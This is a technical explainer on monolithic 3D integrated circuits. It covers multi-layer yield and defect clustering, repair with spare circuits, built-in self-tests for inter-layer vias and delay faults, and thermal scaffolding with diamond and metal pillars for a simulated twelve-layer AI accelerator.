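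At a yield of 90%, a manufacturer has to make about 13.3 dies to get twelve good ones. If each of the eleven bonds between them succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of stacks survive assembly, so each good twelve-die stack takes about 15 dies. A monolithic manufacturer with the same yield per layer has to build about 42 layers for each good twelve-layer chip.

Testing a half-finished monolithic chip would help only a little. Hundreds of chips share a wafer, and the factory deposits and etches each new layer across all of them at once. It can abandon a wafer that has too many bad chips, but it can't remove the bad ones and continue with the rest, so it builds good circuits on top of chips that are already useless.

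Bonding whole wafers together has the same drawback, because the factory can't remove defective dies first. *3D-Carbon* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the yields of all the dies in a wafer-to-wafer stack. *Adaptive 3D-IC TSV Fault Tolerance Structure Generation* (2018) starts with the same product and also multiplies by the yields of every bonding step and every set of through-silicon vias. Sinha and colleagues therefore limit the benefit of known-good dies to stacks assembled from individual dies.

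### When defects cluster

Real defects cluster more than the Poisson model assumes. A scratch damages many neighbouring circuits, and a faulty machine may shed particles on one side of a wafer. In nanotube circuits, a single metallic tube can be hundreds of micrometres long and disable a run of neighbouring blocks. Clustering puts several defects on each of a few chips and leaves more chips with none.

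The difference matters most for large circuits. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* gives an example in which each circuit element has a one-in-ten-million chance of failing. The Poisson yield falls from 97% at about 260,000 elements to 0.12% at about 67 million. According to the paper, the Poisson model badly underestimates the yield of such complex chips.

A common correction is the negative binomial model, which *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), another cost model, uses for dies:

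Y = (1 + DA/α)^(−α)

The formula comes from assuming that defect density varies from place to place according to a gamma distribution, then averaging the Poisson yield over that distribution. A small α means the defects are strongly clustered, and as α grows the formula approaches the Poisson yield, exp(−DA). In the 7 nm example, α is 10, so the clustering is fairly weak.

The table applies both models to layers with the same defect density and area as before.

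| Full-size layers | Average defects per chip | Poisson yield | Clustered yield, α = 10 | Clustered yield, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 66% | 66% | 68% |
| 12 | 1.26 | 28% | 30% | 38% |

Even these modest improvements depend on defects clustering in the same places in every layer, a condition that doesn't arise in a flat chip. The table assumes this by treating the twelve layers as one large area. The assumption is realistic if the defects are always concentrated near the wafer's edge, or if one machine leaves the same pattern each time. If the clusters land in different places in different layers, the layers' yields multiply as before. With α = 2, the twelve-layer yield would then be only 29%, almost the same as without clustering. Engineers can't tell which figure is right from measurements of single layers. They would need maps of the defects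 in successive layers of the same wafers.

### Repairing chips with spare circuits

Memory chip makers save some defective chips by building in spare rows and columns of cells. They test each array and blow tiny fuses that redirect the address of a bad row to a spare one. If each transistor has a one in ten million chance of failing, a block of 1,024 rows with 1,024 SRAM cells in each would have an average of 0.63 bad rows. Only 53% of such blocks would work without spares, compared with more than 99.9% with four spare rows.

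Logic is less regular than memory, so designers usually provide whole spare units. The full design of NVIDIA's H100 processor, for example, has 144 computing units, and the main server version uses 132 of them. If each unit had a yield of 99%, all 144 would work in only 24% of chips, but nearly every chip would have at least 132 good ones. Spare units don't help if shared circuits such as the power supply or clock fail.

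Spare rows can't compensate for a failure rate of 2% per transistor. A row of 1,024 SRAM cells would have about 120 bad transistors, so every row would be faulty, including the spares. The failure rate must fall by several orders of magnitude before repair becomes useful.

In a monolithic chip, a spare can sit directly above or below the circuit it replaces, connected by a short wire. Ze'ev Wurman, chief software architect of MonolithIC 3D, has described a scheme that duplicates each logic layer. If a logic cone (the gates that feed one storage element) is faulty, its duplicate takes over. Suppose a layer has a million cones and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty. Only 37% of layers would have no faulty cones, but the chance that a layer has a cone whose duplicate is also faulty would be about one in a million.

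Wurman estimates that the resulting yield is close to 100% for chips of any size, but the design requires one repair layer for each logic layer. He also proposes a cheaper version in which one repair layer serves several others. Both proposals come from a company with a commercial interest in the technology. The near-perfect yield also requires the two copies to fail independently, and a defect cluster that runs through both layers could disable a cone and its duplicate together.

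Sharing existing circuits takes less area than duplicating them. A processor core works through each instruction in stages, with a separate unit for each stage. In *3DFAR*, Bagherzadeh and Bertacco proposed a multi-core processor that can assemble a working core from good stage units in different layers. Two cores with different broken stages could then be combined into one working core, whereas disabling every faulty core would lose both. The design takes 7% more area than an unprotected one.

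Repair at the factory doesn't help with units that fail later. *R2D3* (Bagherzadeh, Amarnath and colleagues, 2020) presents a repair engine that works throughout the life of a 3D processor, designed for new technologies with low yield and high failure rates. Detection circuits check the processor while it runs, and replay an operation once to find the faulty unit. A controller then uses crossbars, which are grids of switches, to route work around that unit. It also manages the work to reduce damage from ageing.

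R2D3 covers 96% of defects. It reduces the drift in the transistors' threshold voltage by 53%, improves performance over eight years by 78%, and makes the mean time to failure 2.16 times as long. These figures come from modelling a design. The improvements are relative to an eight-core 3D processor with no reliability management, so simpler measures, such as switching off failed cores, might provide part of the same benefit.

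R2D3 misses 4% of defects, which is a concern for any system whose output affects safety. If chips averaged 1.26 defects, as in the twelve-layer example, about 5% of them would have at least one defect that R2D3 missed. Some of these defects would cause crashes, and others might cause silent data corruption. Factory tests would catch many of these defects before sale, but not those that appear later.

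### Whether low yield means more latent defects

Low yield matters for reliability if the process also leaves more latent defects in the chips that pass. Some link is likely, because dust and misalignment can cause both fatal and latent defects.

A simple model assumes that for every fatal defect there are g latent ones, spread in the same way. In the Poisson model the average number of fatal defects per chip is DA, which equals −ln Y. The average number of latent defects is g times that, and the share of passing chips with at least one is

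L = 1 − Y^g

This example assumes g = 0.01, or one latent defect for every hundred fatal ones, purely for illustration. About 1,050 of every million passing chips would have a latent defect at a yield of 90%, about 4,200 at 66%, and about 12,600 at 28%. The last figure is twelve times the first because the twelve-layer chip has twelve times the circuitry. Twelve separate flat chips would have as many latent defects in total, but an operator could replace just the one that failed.

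Clustering reduces the risk for chips that pass without repair, because they are more likely to come from clean parts of the wafer. With α = 2, the twelve-layer figure falls from about 12,600 to 7,700 per million. Clustering raises the risk for repaired chips, because they probably came from dirtier regions. In the clustered model, a chip with k repaired defects has on average (α + k)/α times as many latent defects as a chip with none, so with α = 2 a single repair raises the average by half and four repairs triple it. Spare circuits can therefore restore yield without making repaired chips as reliable as those that never needed repair.

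Experience with flat silicon chips supports the link between low yield and later failure. In the 1990s, engineers at Philips found that, among chips the company had sold, those from low-yield batches failed more often. Some manufacturers now reject chips that pass every test but come from a part of the wafer where most of their neighbours failed. This screening needs no extra measurement on the chip itself. In a monolithic chip, engineers could extend it to neighbours in the layers above and below.

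Yield is still an imperfect guide to reliability, because some causes of low yield leave no latent defects in the chips that pass testing. If a design error makes half the chips too slow, the chips that pass the speed test may be sound. A process can also have a high yield and a serious wear-out problem, for example if every transistor works on the first day and then drifts.

The cause of the failures in the Illinois chip matters more than their number. If the 2% of transistors that failed lay under torn pieces of membrane, the others might be unaffected. If they failed because their contacts had slightly too much resistance, many of the working transistors could be close to the same limit. O'Boyle reports good uniformity and low variability, which is mild evidence against many transistors being borderline. Stronger evidence would come from stressing several thousand working transistors with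 heat and voltage and checking whether those that fail had unusual currents at the start.

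## Built-in tests for the vias between layers

A monolithic chip also needs working vias between its layers. According to *Advances in Testing and Design-for-Test Solutions for M3D Integrated Circuits*, by Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, there can be up to 100 million inter-layer vias per square millimetre, or 10 billion on a chip of one square centimetre. They are too small and too close together for a test probe to touch, and most lie deep inside the chip. A group at Duke University has therefore designed built-in self-tests, which are small circuits on the chip that send known signals through the vias and check what arrives on the other side.

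### How vias fail

The Duke group assumes that the factory makes each upper layer by bonding a thin silicon film to the layer below, with oxide on both surfaces. The Illinois chip also has bonded films, while the SkyWater chip's nanotubes need no such bond. Koneru (2019) explains in *Test and Design-for-Testability Solutions for Monolithic 3D Integrated Circuits* that bonding requires a surface roughness below 0.5 nm, and that particles can hold the surfaces apart over a large area. Even a small variation in roughness can leave voids a few nanometres across, which factories can't eliminate completely.

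The factory etches the holes for the vias after bonding, so a hole may run through a void. Copper fills a hole completely only if thin starting films have coated its walls evenly, and a void can interrupt that coating. The finished via then has a gap or a narrow spot. If the void reaches the next hole, it can leave a conducting path between the two vias.

Chaudhuri, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Built-in Self-Test and Fault Localization for Inter-Layer Vias*, sort the faults by their electrical effect.

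| Fault | Typical cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The via misses the metal pad it should land on | Resistance of about a million ohms; the signal doesn't get through |
| Short | A particle, or metal that has spread through the insulator | Two vias carry the same signal |
| Stuck signal | A break that leaves the far end at a fixed voltage | The via always reads 0 or always reads 1 |
| Small delay | A void, hairline crack or pinhole in the via | Resistance of thousands to hundreds of thousands of ohms; the signal arrives late |

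Ordinary vias, which join the wiring levels within a layer, are less prone to these faults. Chaudhuri, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Built-In Self-Test of High-Density and Realistic ILV Layouts* (2023) that these vias do not cross a bonded joint.

### Testing four vias

The simplest version of the self-test needs only two patterns. For four vias in a row, the circuit sends 0101 in one clock cycle, so that each via carries the opposite value to its neighbours, and 1010 in the next. On the far side, three XOR gates each compare one pair of neighbours and output 1 if the two values differ. AND gates then combine the three results into a single bit, which is 1 only if every pair differs. The vias pass if this bit is 1 in both cycles.

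| Condition of the vias | Arrives after 0101 | XOR results | Arrives after 1010 | XOR results | Final bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sound | 0101 | 1, 1, 1 | 1010 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 (pass) |
| Second via open and reading 0 | 0001 | 0, 0, 1 | 1010 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 (fail) |
| Second and third vias shorted | 0111 | 1, 0, 0 | 1000 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 (fail) |

The open via in this example always reads 0, so the fault shows only when the circuit sends it a 1, which is why the test needs both patterns. The test signal reaches the vias through a chain of inverters. In a short, the via nearer the start of the chain sets the value of both, so the two vias match in both cycles. A single open fails one cycle and a short fails both, but two separate opens can also fail both, so failing both cycles doesn't prove there is a short.

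This test misses a faulty row of vias only if every via is stuck and the stuck values alternate. If only some are stuck, a stuck via is next to a working one somewhere in the row, and that pair will match in one of the cycles. Banerjee and colleagues put the chance of a masked fault at 2/3ⁿ for n vias. This assumes that each via is equally likely to be sound, stuck at 0 or stuck at 1, so the test misses two of 3ⁿ equally likely combinations. The chance is 2/81, or about 2.5%, for four vias and about one in 21 million for 16. Real vias are far more likely to be sound than stuck, so the true risk is much lower. If each via had a 1% chance of being stuck, split evenly between 0 and 1, the test would miss about one in 800 million four-via rows.

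A defect in the test circuit is a bigger worry. If the output of the last AND gate is stuck at 1, the circuit passes every set of vias, even faulty ones. The group's dual self-test adds a second checking path with the opposite logic. Its XNOR gates output 0 when neighbouring vias differ, and OR gates combine the results, so sound vias produce a 1 on the first path and a 0 on the second. A stuck wire that makes one path always indicate a pass does not affect the other.

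Unless every via is stuck, a faulty via is now masked only if both checking paths also have faults. Chaudhuri and colleagues calculate that the chance of masking is about 2.7 in 10,000 for a group of 16 vias, if each via and each point in the test circuit has a 1% chance of being faulty. Because masking requires three simultaneous faults, cutting the 1% to 0.1% would make it about a thousand times rarer. The dual self-test also fails a chip when only the test circuit is faulty, so the extra gates slightly reduce yield.

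### Coverage and cost

Banerjee and colleagues report that the two patterns find nearly 100% of opens, shorts and stuck signals, even when several faults occur at once. Chaudhuri and colleagues measured the overhead by adding self-tests to four simulated two-layer designs. They compared the dual self-test with a shared version, in which one test circuit serves several groups of vias in turn.

| Design | Vias tested | Dual: added area | Dual: added delay on slowest path | Shared: added area | Shared: added delay on slowest path |
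|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption circuit | 384 | 1.8% | 116% | 2.4% | 13% |
| Video decoder | 288 | 0.8% | 16% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Processor core, first version | 1,056 | 1.2% | 55% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Processor core, second version | 1,056 | 1.2% | 42% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The test circuits add little area, but the dual self-test would slow the path that limits the clock speed, so the encryption circuit would run at less than half its original speed. The shared version avoids most of this slowdown because it needs fewer test circuits. It can also narrow a fault down to two or three vias. It sends 13 patterns instead of two, and 13 is the minimum needed to cover every way that a changing signal on one via can disturb its neighbour.

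Both versions assume that the vias are arranged in regular rows, where each can short only to the via on either side. In practice, design software scatters vias to reduce wire length, so one via may have many neighbours, and some of them may carry signals in the opposite direction. The 2023 design by Chaudhuri and colleagues handles irregular layouts with three test patterns. Checking every pair would take too long, so their software leaves out pairs that are unlikely to short. The test's coverage depends on how well the software predicts where shorts occur.

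Jahanirad, Menbari and colleagues (2025), in *Effective fault detection in M3D ICs*, also address irregular layouts. They group the vias into clusters by how likely faults are, then move a test value from via to via within each cluster. This detects all stuck signals and shorts within a cluster, and most combinations of several faults. The combinations it misses matter because one void can damage several vias. In one benchmark circuit with 64 clusters, the method added 1.03% to the area and 0.82% to the power.

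These figures all come from simulated designs. The simulations show that the circuits find the faults engineers put into the model, but they don't show how often real vias fail in those ways.

The Duke designs also have few vias. The processor cores have about 1,800 per square millimetre, about 1/55,000 of the maximum density. In the 45 nm process that Chaudhuri and colleagues simulated, an average logic gate covers at least 1.4 square micrometres, enough area for about 140 vias at the maximum density. A chip with vias that dense would have no space for a test gate beside each one, so an overhead near 1% is realistic only for designs with few vias.

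### Vias that conduct poorly

Partial faults are harder to find than clean breaks and solid shorts. In circuit simulations by Chaudhuri and colleagues, a self-test running at 2 GHz detected opens of 25,000 ohms or more. At 0.5 GHz it detected only those above 110,000 ohms, because a slower clock gives a late signal more time to arrive. The test found shorts of up to 12,000 ohms with extra delay circuits at the inputs, but only up to 130 ohms without them. Partial shorts can have resistances of several hundred thousand ohms, so the test misses most of that range.

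Some partial faults are latent defects, because voids in vias tend to grow. The 2023 design includes adjustable delays that make the test stricter than normal operation, so it can reject a via that is slow but still fast enough to work. However, a stricter test also rejects some vias that would never have caused trouble.

An operator can run the same tests after the chip is in service. Wear usually shows up first as a small delay, so the tests may catch a failing via before it causes errors. The chip could then switch to a spare via if it has one. But a via can't carry its normal signal during a test, so the operator has to run the tests at start-up or between jobs. A via that fails during a long job may keep causing errors until the job ends.

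### Voids and coupling under the transistors

Via tests don't check the transistors, although the same voids can affect them. The insulator under an upper-layer transistor can be so thin that a wire in the layer below acts as an unwanted second gate, which makes the transistor's speed depend on the data in that wire. In Koneru's simulations with 23 nm of insulator, an n-type transistor had a threshold voltage of 161 mV when the wire below it was at 0 V, but only 52 mV when the wire was at 1 V. With 100 nm of insulator, these were 126 and 104 mV.

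A void changes this coupling. Silicon oxide has a dielectric constant of 3.9 and an empty void has one of about 1, so each nanometre of void weakens the coupling as much as 3.9 nm of oxide would. If a void takes up 12.5 nm of a 23 nm insulator, the equivalent oxide thickness is

10.5 + 3.9 × 12.5 ≈ 59 nm

Such a void directly under the transistor raised the threshold voltage from 52 to 94 mV when the wire was at 1 V, which slows the transistor. When the wire was at 0 V, the void lowered the threshold from 161 to 136 mV, which speeds the transistor up. The 42 mV rise is nearly as large as the 50 mV that the imec team allowed for ten years of drift. In a 100 nm insulator, the same void shifted the threshold by only 3 mV.

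A thicker insulator would solve much of the problem, but it would also make the vias longer, which adds resistance and delay.

### How small delays escape

A delay test sends a changing signal along a path and checks that it arrives before the next clock edge. It can detect a fault only if the added delay is greater than the path's slack, the spare time before that edge. If the clock period is 1 nanosecond and a fault adds 0.1 nanoseconds, the test will detect the fault along a path that normally takes 0.95 nanoseconds but not along one that takes 0.7.

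Test software looks for the slowest path through each place where a fault might occur. It relies on predicted delays, but voids and coupling can make these predictions wrong, so the path it tests may not be the slowest one in a particular chip.

Koneru simulated 50 defective versions of each of three circuits, with defects in up to 10% of the gates, and estimated how many delay faults would escape standard tests. With 23 nm of insulator, the estimate rose by up to 10% in the worst-affected circuit. With 100 nm, it changed by about 1% at most. In a few versions it fell, because the defects left less slack on the tested paths.

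Coupling between neighbouring vias can reduce test quality even when it changes delays only slightly. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that it changed delays by only about 0.2% of the clock period when the vias were sound. When they added delays of that size to some of the vias, their measure of via faults that escape testing rose by 17% in the encryption circuit and about fivefold in the video decoder, though from a very low value in the decoder. Escaped delay faults are one reason a chip can pass its tests and still compute wrongly.

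### Good chips that fail

Delay tests can also reject good chips. To load a test pattern, the tester links the chip's storage elements into long chains and shifts the bits through them. Far more circuits switch at once than in normal use, and the surge of current makes the supply voltage drop. Gates are slower at lower voltage, so a signal in a good chip may arrive too late and fail the test.

Monolithic chips are especially prone to this. Their smaller footprint leaves room for fewer power connections, and in the designs that Banerjee and colleagues describe, current reaches the bottom layer through the top layer's power wiring. Many bits in a test pattern don't affect whether it detects its target fault, so they propose using software to set those bits to minimise switching in the top layer. In simulations, this eliminated the false rejects in every design they tried.

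Koneru improved the power wiring instead, and simulated the result on a processor with a 0.7 V supply. In tests limited to 60% of the full switching budget, the new wiring reduced the worst voltage droop from 73 to 55 mV while shifting bits and from 59 to 41 mV while capturing results.

With the original wiring, the same processor's supply drooped by 91 mV when it ran an ordinary sorting program. The limited test caused a droop of only 59 mV, so a chip with a slow path might pass the test and then fail in service. Engineers need to match the test to the worst droop the chip's real workload will cause. For an accelerator, that worst droop may change with each new AI model.

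### Finding the faulty layer

When a chip fails, engineers need to know which layer is at fault so they can correct the manufacturing process. A wrong signal can cross a via and first show up in another layer, so engineers can add observation points that record signals leaving a layer through selected vias.

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that choosing which vias get observation points by simulating them one at a time would take about 22,000 days, or 60 years, for a circuit with a million possible faults and 100,000 vias. Their faster method, NodeRank, starts by giving every gate a score of 1. Each gate then divides its score equally among the gates it feeds, and the scores eventually collect at the vias and storage elements. The vias with the highest totals get the observation points because they reveal the most about gates that other vias would miss.

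This can help the factory tell a lower layer damaged by later heating from an upper layer that was badly made, though it can't save the failed chip.

### IEEE 1838 and dedicated test layers

IEEE 1838 already standardizes test access for bonded stacks. It specifies a common test interface for each chip and wrapper cells, which can set or record a signal, at the connections between chips. Engineers can use these to test each chip separately and then the connections.

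Monolithic chips may have too many vias to put wrapper cells on each one. Koneru, who worked from a draft of the standard, assumes that a wrapper cell takes at least three gates and that every via needs one at each end. One example circuit has 13,460 vias between two layers of about 40,000 gates each. The wrapper cells would add about another 40,000 gates to each layer, doubling the area.

Koneru proposes putting the test circuits in separate layers between the working layers. A test layer can also have probe pads, so the factory can test a half-finished chip. Without the test layer, the factory couldn't test some of the logic until it had made the vias that logic needs. To test the vias, the layer links them into a ring and circulates a pattern of ones and zeros. In simulations, this test detected all complete opens and shorts.

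In Koneru's cost model, test layers make the example circuit up to 40% cheaper than wrapper cells do. For a multiplier with 7,261 vias and about three times as many gates, test layers cost up to 11% more than wrapper cells when the yield of the via step is below 99%. In a larger version of the multiplier, test layers are cheaper above about 20,000 vias per square millimetre.

These savings are probably overestimated. The cost formula includes the bonding and via steps for each test layer, but not the cost of making that layer's transistors and wiring. In the 65 nm example, bonding and vias cost $1,860 per wafer, while the transistors and wiring of a full working layer cost $12,600. A test layer could be simpler than a working layer, but its transistors and wiring would still add to the cost. It would also add a bonded joint and reheat everything below it.

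Wrapper cells add less area when via density is low. A scheme based on IEEE 1838 increased the area of Chaudhuri and colleagues' four designs by 1.1 to 1.9%, about the same as their shared self-test. Many of the vias already led to storage elements that could also serve as wrapper cells. However, the standard provides no on-chip way to locate a faulty via, so the tester has to export the results for analysis. Designers can save more area by using storage elements deeper inside a layer, but the test then also covers the logic between those elements and the vias, so a failure could come from either the via or the logic.

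## A twelve-layer accelerator design and the heat trapped between layers

A monolithic chip can pass every via and delay test and still overheat when all its layers work at once. *Thermal Scaffolding for Ultra-Dense 3D Integrated Circuits*, a 2023 paper by Rich, Hagiwara and colleagues at Stanford University and Fujitsu, describes a simulated AI accelerator with twelve computing layers and proposes a way to cool it. Nobody has built the chip, but Stanford researchers have since tested the cooling method on a small piece of hardware.

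The main design stacks copies of Gemmini, an accelerator based on a systolic array, which is a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours. SRAM cache lies between the computing layers. Each computing layer gives off an average of 53 watts of heat per square centimetre, so twelve layers give off 636.

### Why buried layers get hot

Heat from a buried layer has to cross every layer between it and the heatsink. Much of that path is the porous insulator around the wires. Chip makers keep their recipes for this insulator secret, so Rich and colleagues estimated its conductivity from published data on porous materials. Their estimate is about 0.2 watts per metre per kelvin (W/m/K), compared with about 140 for bulk silicon. Heat can't easily go around the insulator either. *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design* (2025) points out that thinning a layer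 helps heat cross it but makes it harder for heat to spread sideways, and that a hot spot in one layer also warms the layers next to it.

A formula gives the temperature of the hottest layer. Suppose a chip has N identical layers, each producing heat q per unit area, and all the heat leaves through a heatsink on one side. The heatsink removes h watts per square metre for each degree of temperature difference across it, so the heat from all N layers causes a temperature rise of qN/h.

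Let r be the thermal resistance of one layer. The layer next to the heatsink carries the heat of all N layers, which adds a rise of qrN. The next one carries the heat of N − 1 layers, and so on down to the farthest layer, which carries only its own. The total is

ΔT ≈ qN/h + qr[N + (N − 1) + … + 1] = qN/h + qrN(N + 1)/2

Going from three layers to twelve multiplies the heatsink term by 4 and the layer term by 13, because the sum in the layer term rises from 6 to 78.

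The study assumes a very good heatsink (h = 10⁶ W/m²/K) and finds that in a three-layer stack, the layers cause 85% of the temperature rise. For the formula to give the same share, r must be about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ m²K/W, the resistance of 0.57 µm of the porous insulator. With that r, the formula predicts a share of 88% at four layers. Stanford's Subhasish Mitra, a co-author of the study, gives the same figure in his slides (Mitra, in *N3XT 3D MOSAIC*).

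| Computing layers | Rise across heatsink | Rise across layers | Total rise | Total rise at 95 W/cm² per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 °C | 9 °C | 11 °C | 19 °C |
| 4 | 2.1 °C | 15 °C | 17 °C | 31 °C |
| 12 | 6.4 °C | 117 °C | 123 °C | 221 °C |

The last column is for the hottest part of each layer, the systolic array, which gives off 95 W/cm² at its peak. It assumes that these hot areas lie directly above one another and that no heat spreads sideways. The study limits the chip to 125 °C and cools it with water at 100 °C, which allows a rise of 25 °C. By the last column, at most three layers fit within this limit. The full simulations also give a maximum of three with existing cooling methods. For twelve layers, they give a rise of about 250 °C, somewhat more than the formula does.

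At twelve layers, even a perfect heatsink would lower the temperature estimated at average power by just 6 °C, but only because the assumed heatsink is already so good. In *Analytical and Numerical Modeling of the Thermal Performance of Three-Dimensional Integrated Circuits*, Jain, Jones and colleagues (2010) found that the heatsink and package matter more than the bond between chips in bonded stacks with ordinary cooling. In their example, two 1 cm² chips give off 10 W each, and the hotter one is 43.8 °C above its surroundings. Making the bond conduct ten times better lowers this only to 37.4 °C, because most of the rise is across the heatsink and package.

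Their heatsink has a heat transfer coefficient of about 5,000 W/m²/K, 1/200 of the Stanford figure. On the twelve-layer chip, it would account for more than 90% of a temperature rise of well over 1,000 °C. A chip with this much power therefore needs a far better heatsink, and its layers become the main obstacle to cooling only once it has one.

Heat also increases the current that leaks through transistors, which produces more heat. If a chip's temperature rises by R degrees per watt, and each degree adds g watts of leakage, a chip that would give off P watts without the extra leakage settles at

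ΔT = RP/(1 − gR)

As gR approaches 1, the chip no longer has a stable temperature. Barua, Udoy and Aziz (2026), in *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs*, call the extreme case thermal runaway. *Iterative Layout-Aware Power, Thermal, and IR-Drop Co-Optimization*, from imec, describes software that alternately recalculates power and temperature to check whether they converge. The workflow in the 2023 study estimates power and then temperature, without repeating the calculation. Its temperature estimates could therefore be too low, especially for designs that already run hot.

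### Diamond insulator and metal pillars

Thermal scaffolding combines an insulator that carries heat sideways with metal pillars that carry it from layer to layer. The insulator is a film of polycrystalline diamond, which consists of many tiny crystals. In the simulations, its thermal conductivity along the film is about 105 W/m/K, roughly 500 times that of the porous insulator.

Diamond slows signals more than the porous insulator does because it adds more capacitance to the wires. Its dielectric constant, which determines how much capacitance it adds, is about 4, twice that of the porous insulator. The designers therefore use diamond only in the top 240 nm of each layer's wiring, where most of the wires carry power, and keep the porous insulator around the fine signal wires below.

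The pillars are columns of ordinary chip wiring, 100 nm square, with as many vias as will fit between adjacent wiring levels. The software adds evenly spaced pillars to each heat source until the simulated temperature falls below the target. If a source of area A needs P pillars, the spacing is the square root of A/P.

Pillars can't pass through a block of SRAM, so heat from the middle of the block must travel sideways to reach one. In a six-layer version of the chip, one block 25 µm square added 15 °C with the porous insulator beneath it and 5 °C with diamond. To keep the added temperature rise within 3 °C per layer, each pillar must be within 300 nm of the pillar in the next layer if the insulator is porous, while diamond eases alignment by allowing up to 1 µm.

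| Way of cooling twelve layers | Extra area | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods | 78% | 17% |
| Pillars without diamond | 34% | 7% |
| Pillars and diamond, 2023 | 10% | 3% |
| Pillars and diamond, later placement method | 5.5% | Not given |

The existing methods in this comparison fill empty space with metal, move hot units apart, and give the heaviest tasks to the layers that cool best. With these methods, and the same extra area and delay as scaffolding, the twelve-layer chip would exceed 353 °C.

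Both area figures for scaffolding are for the same goal of keeping twelve accelerator layers at about 125 °C. *The Future of Cooling 3D ICs*, a 2026 set of slides by Rich, Demirel and colleagues, gives the lower figure, which Mitra credits to work presented in 2024 on where to put the vias and diamond. The newer software simulates the temperature, adjusts the scaffolding around the hot spots and repeats, so the saving comes from better placement rather than a better kind of diamond. The slides give a temperature rise of 24 °C with scaffolding and 251 °C without it.

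Scaffolding worked about as well in two other designs. It allowed 13 layers of a general-purpose processor with 10.6% extra area, and 12 layers of a preliminary Fujitsu accelerator with 9.4%.

### What the twelve-layer result assumes

All of these designs use a "predictive" 7 nm process, a set of design rules for researchers who don't have access to a factory's own. The simulations don't include manufacturing defects. If each layer had a 90% yield, only 28% of twelve-layer chips would work without repair.

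The study assumes a heatsink that boils water in a porous metal film. Lee (2017) reports that boiling in films thinner than about 35 µm, with pores around 5 µm across, can achieve a heat transfer coefficient above a million W/m²/K. But the water must enter at 100 °C, so every layer runs hotter than that, even the one next to the heatsink. NVIDIA's Rubin racks, by comparison, use coolant at 45 °C. The Arrhenius formula, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, predicts that a layer at 125 °C ages nearly ten times as fast as one at 85 °C. A chip could therefore meet the study's temperature limit and still wear out too soon.

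The team also simulated microfluidic cooling, in which room-temperature water flows through tiny channels in the silicon. This method removes only a tenth as much heat per degree, but because the water is cooler, the chip can heat up more before reaching its temperature limit.

| Cooling | Temperature limit | Layers with existing methods | Layers with scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water, entering at 100 °C | 125 °C | 3 | 12 |
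| Microfluidic, room-temperature water | 125 °C | 5 | 8 |
| Microfluidic, room-temperature water | 85 °C | 3 | 5 |

The fourfold gain therefore depends on a boiling-water heatsink and a temperature limit of 125 °C. If any part of the stack had to stay below 85 °C, that heatsink would be useless, and scaffolding would allow five layers, compared with three for existing methods.

Some assumptions were cautious. For example, the systolic array was busy at most 72% of the time in the simulated workload, but the team scaled its power up as if it were always busy. Other savings would depend on how software schedules the work. In a small example with four heat sources, only one of which ran at a time, one pillar with diamond lowered the peak temperature by 40%, while four pillars without diamond lowered it by 32%. A designer who relied on this would have to guarantee that the scheduler never runs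 all four sources together, or the temperature bound would no longer hold.

### The heater test

The Stanford group tested diamond scaffolding with a heater 30 µm square that gave off 0.1 W. The heater reached 304 °C on ordinary silicon oxide and 48 °C on the scaffold. For this heater and two larger ones, the scaffold reduced the temperature rise by a factor of 10 to 11.

This is strong evidence that diamond can carry heat away from a small, intense source. The heater gives off about 11,000 W/cm², more than 100 times the peak of one accelerator layer. But the heater is surrounded by cool material, so heat can escape in every direction. An accelerator layer is full of heat sources and has other hot layers above and below it. Spreading heat sideways can even out the temperature within a layer, but the heat must still leave through the other layers.

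The test structure also used diamond vias instead of copper, had larger dimensions than a 7 nm chip, and was cooled by a cold plate instead of boiling water. It had no transistors, so it couldn't show leakage feedback or whether making the diamond damages circuits. *Diamond thermal matrix demonstration for two-tier 3D integrated circuits* (Malakoutian, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a two-tier scaffold, which is still far short of twelve working layers.

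To simulate the accelerator, the group first built a computer model of the test structure. They adjusted the conductivity of the diamond, the resistance where the heater meets the material below, and the strength of the external cooling until the model matched the measurements. They then changed the model's dimensions, vias, heat source and heatsink to those of the accelerator. At least one of the three fitted values had no earlier measurement to compare with. A correct prediction for a stack with several heated layers would be better evidence for the model than a good fit to one heater.

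### How well thin diamond conducts

The simulations extrapolate to very thin diamond. Rich and colleagues fitted their conductivity model to three films, about 350 nm, 600 nm and 1.9 µm thick, only one of which they grew at 400 °C. The diamond in the design is 240 nm thick, and thin films tend to have small crystals.

A film made of small crystals conducts heat poorly because every boundary between crystals resists heat flow. In the model, the crystals are 160 nm across and each boundary has a resistance of 1.15 × 10⁻⁹ m²K/W. Dividing the crystal size by the boundary resistance gives 139 W/m/K, the most the film could conduct if the crystals themselves had no resistance. Including their resistance lowers the conductivity to 105 W/m/K, the value used in the simulations.

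Liu, Cheng and colleagues, a Chinese group, have since measured lower thermal conductivity in diamond films grown below 400 °C. *High Thermal Conductivity of Back-End-of-Line Compatible Diamond Films* (2026) reports 73 W/m/K for a film 760 nm thick and 86 W/m/K for one 1,000 nm thick. The Stanford group had reported about 300 W/m/K for a film of similar thickness grown at 400 °C.

Part of the gap may come from how the groups measured conductivity. The upper surface of Liu and colleagues' films was too rough for their laser method, so they peeled the films off with adhesive tape and measured the underside, where the crystals are smaller. They also warn that a thin film that conducts heat well has so little thermal resistance that its effect is hard to separate from that of the surrounding surfaces, so several combinations of values can fit the same data. Even so, the lowest conductivity that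 Rich and colleagues considered along the film was about 105 W/m/K, so their range doesn't include the new measurements.

The roughness could also make manufacturing harder, because bonding another silicon film on top requires a very smooth surface and diamond is hard to polish.

The 0.2 W/m/K baseline is also uncertain. In *Resolving the "Thermal Labyrinth" inside 3D-IC Stacks*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) ground and polished more than ten samples of a hybrid-bonded stack to measure what was at each depth.

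| Material | Conductivity (W/m/K) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Porous insulator | about 0.2 | Estimated by Rich and colleagues |
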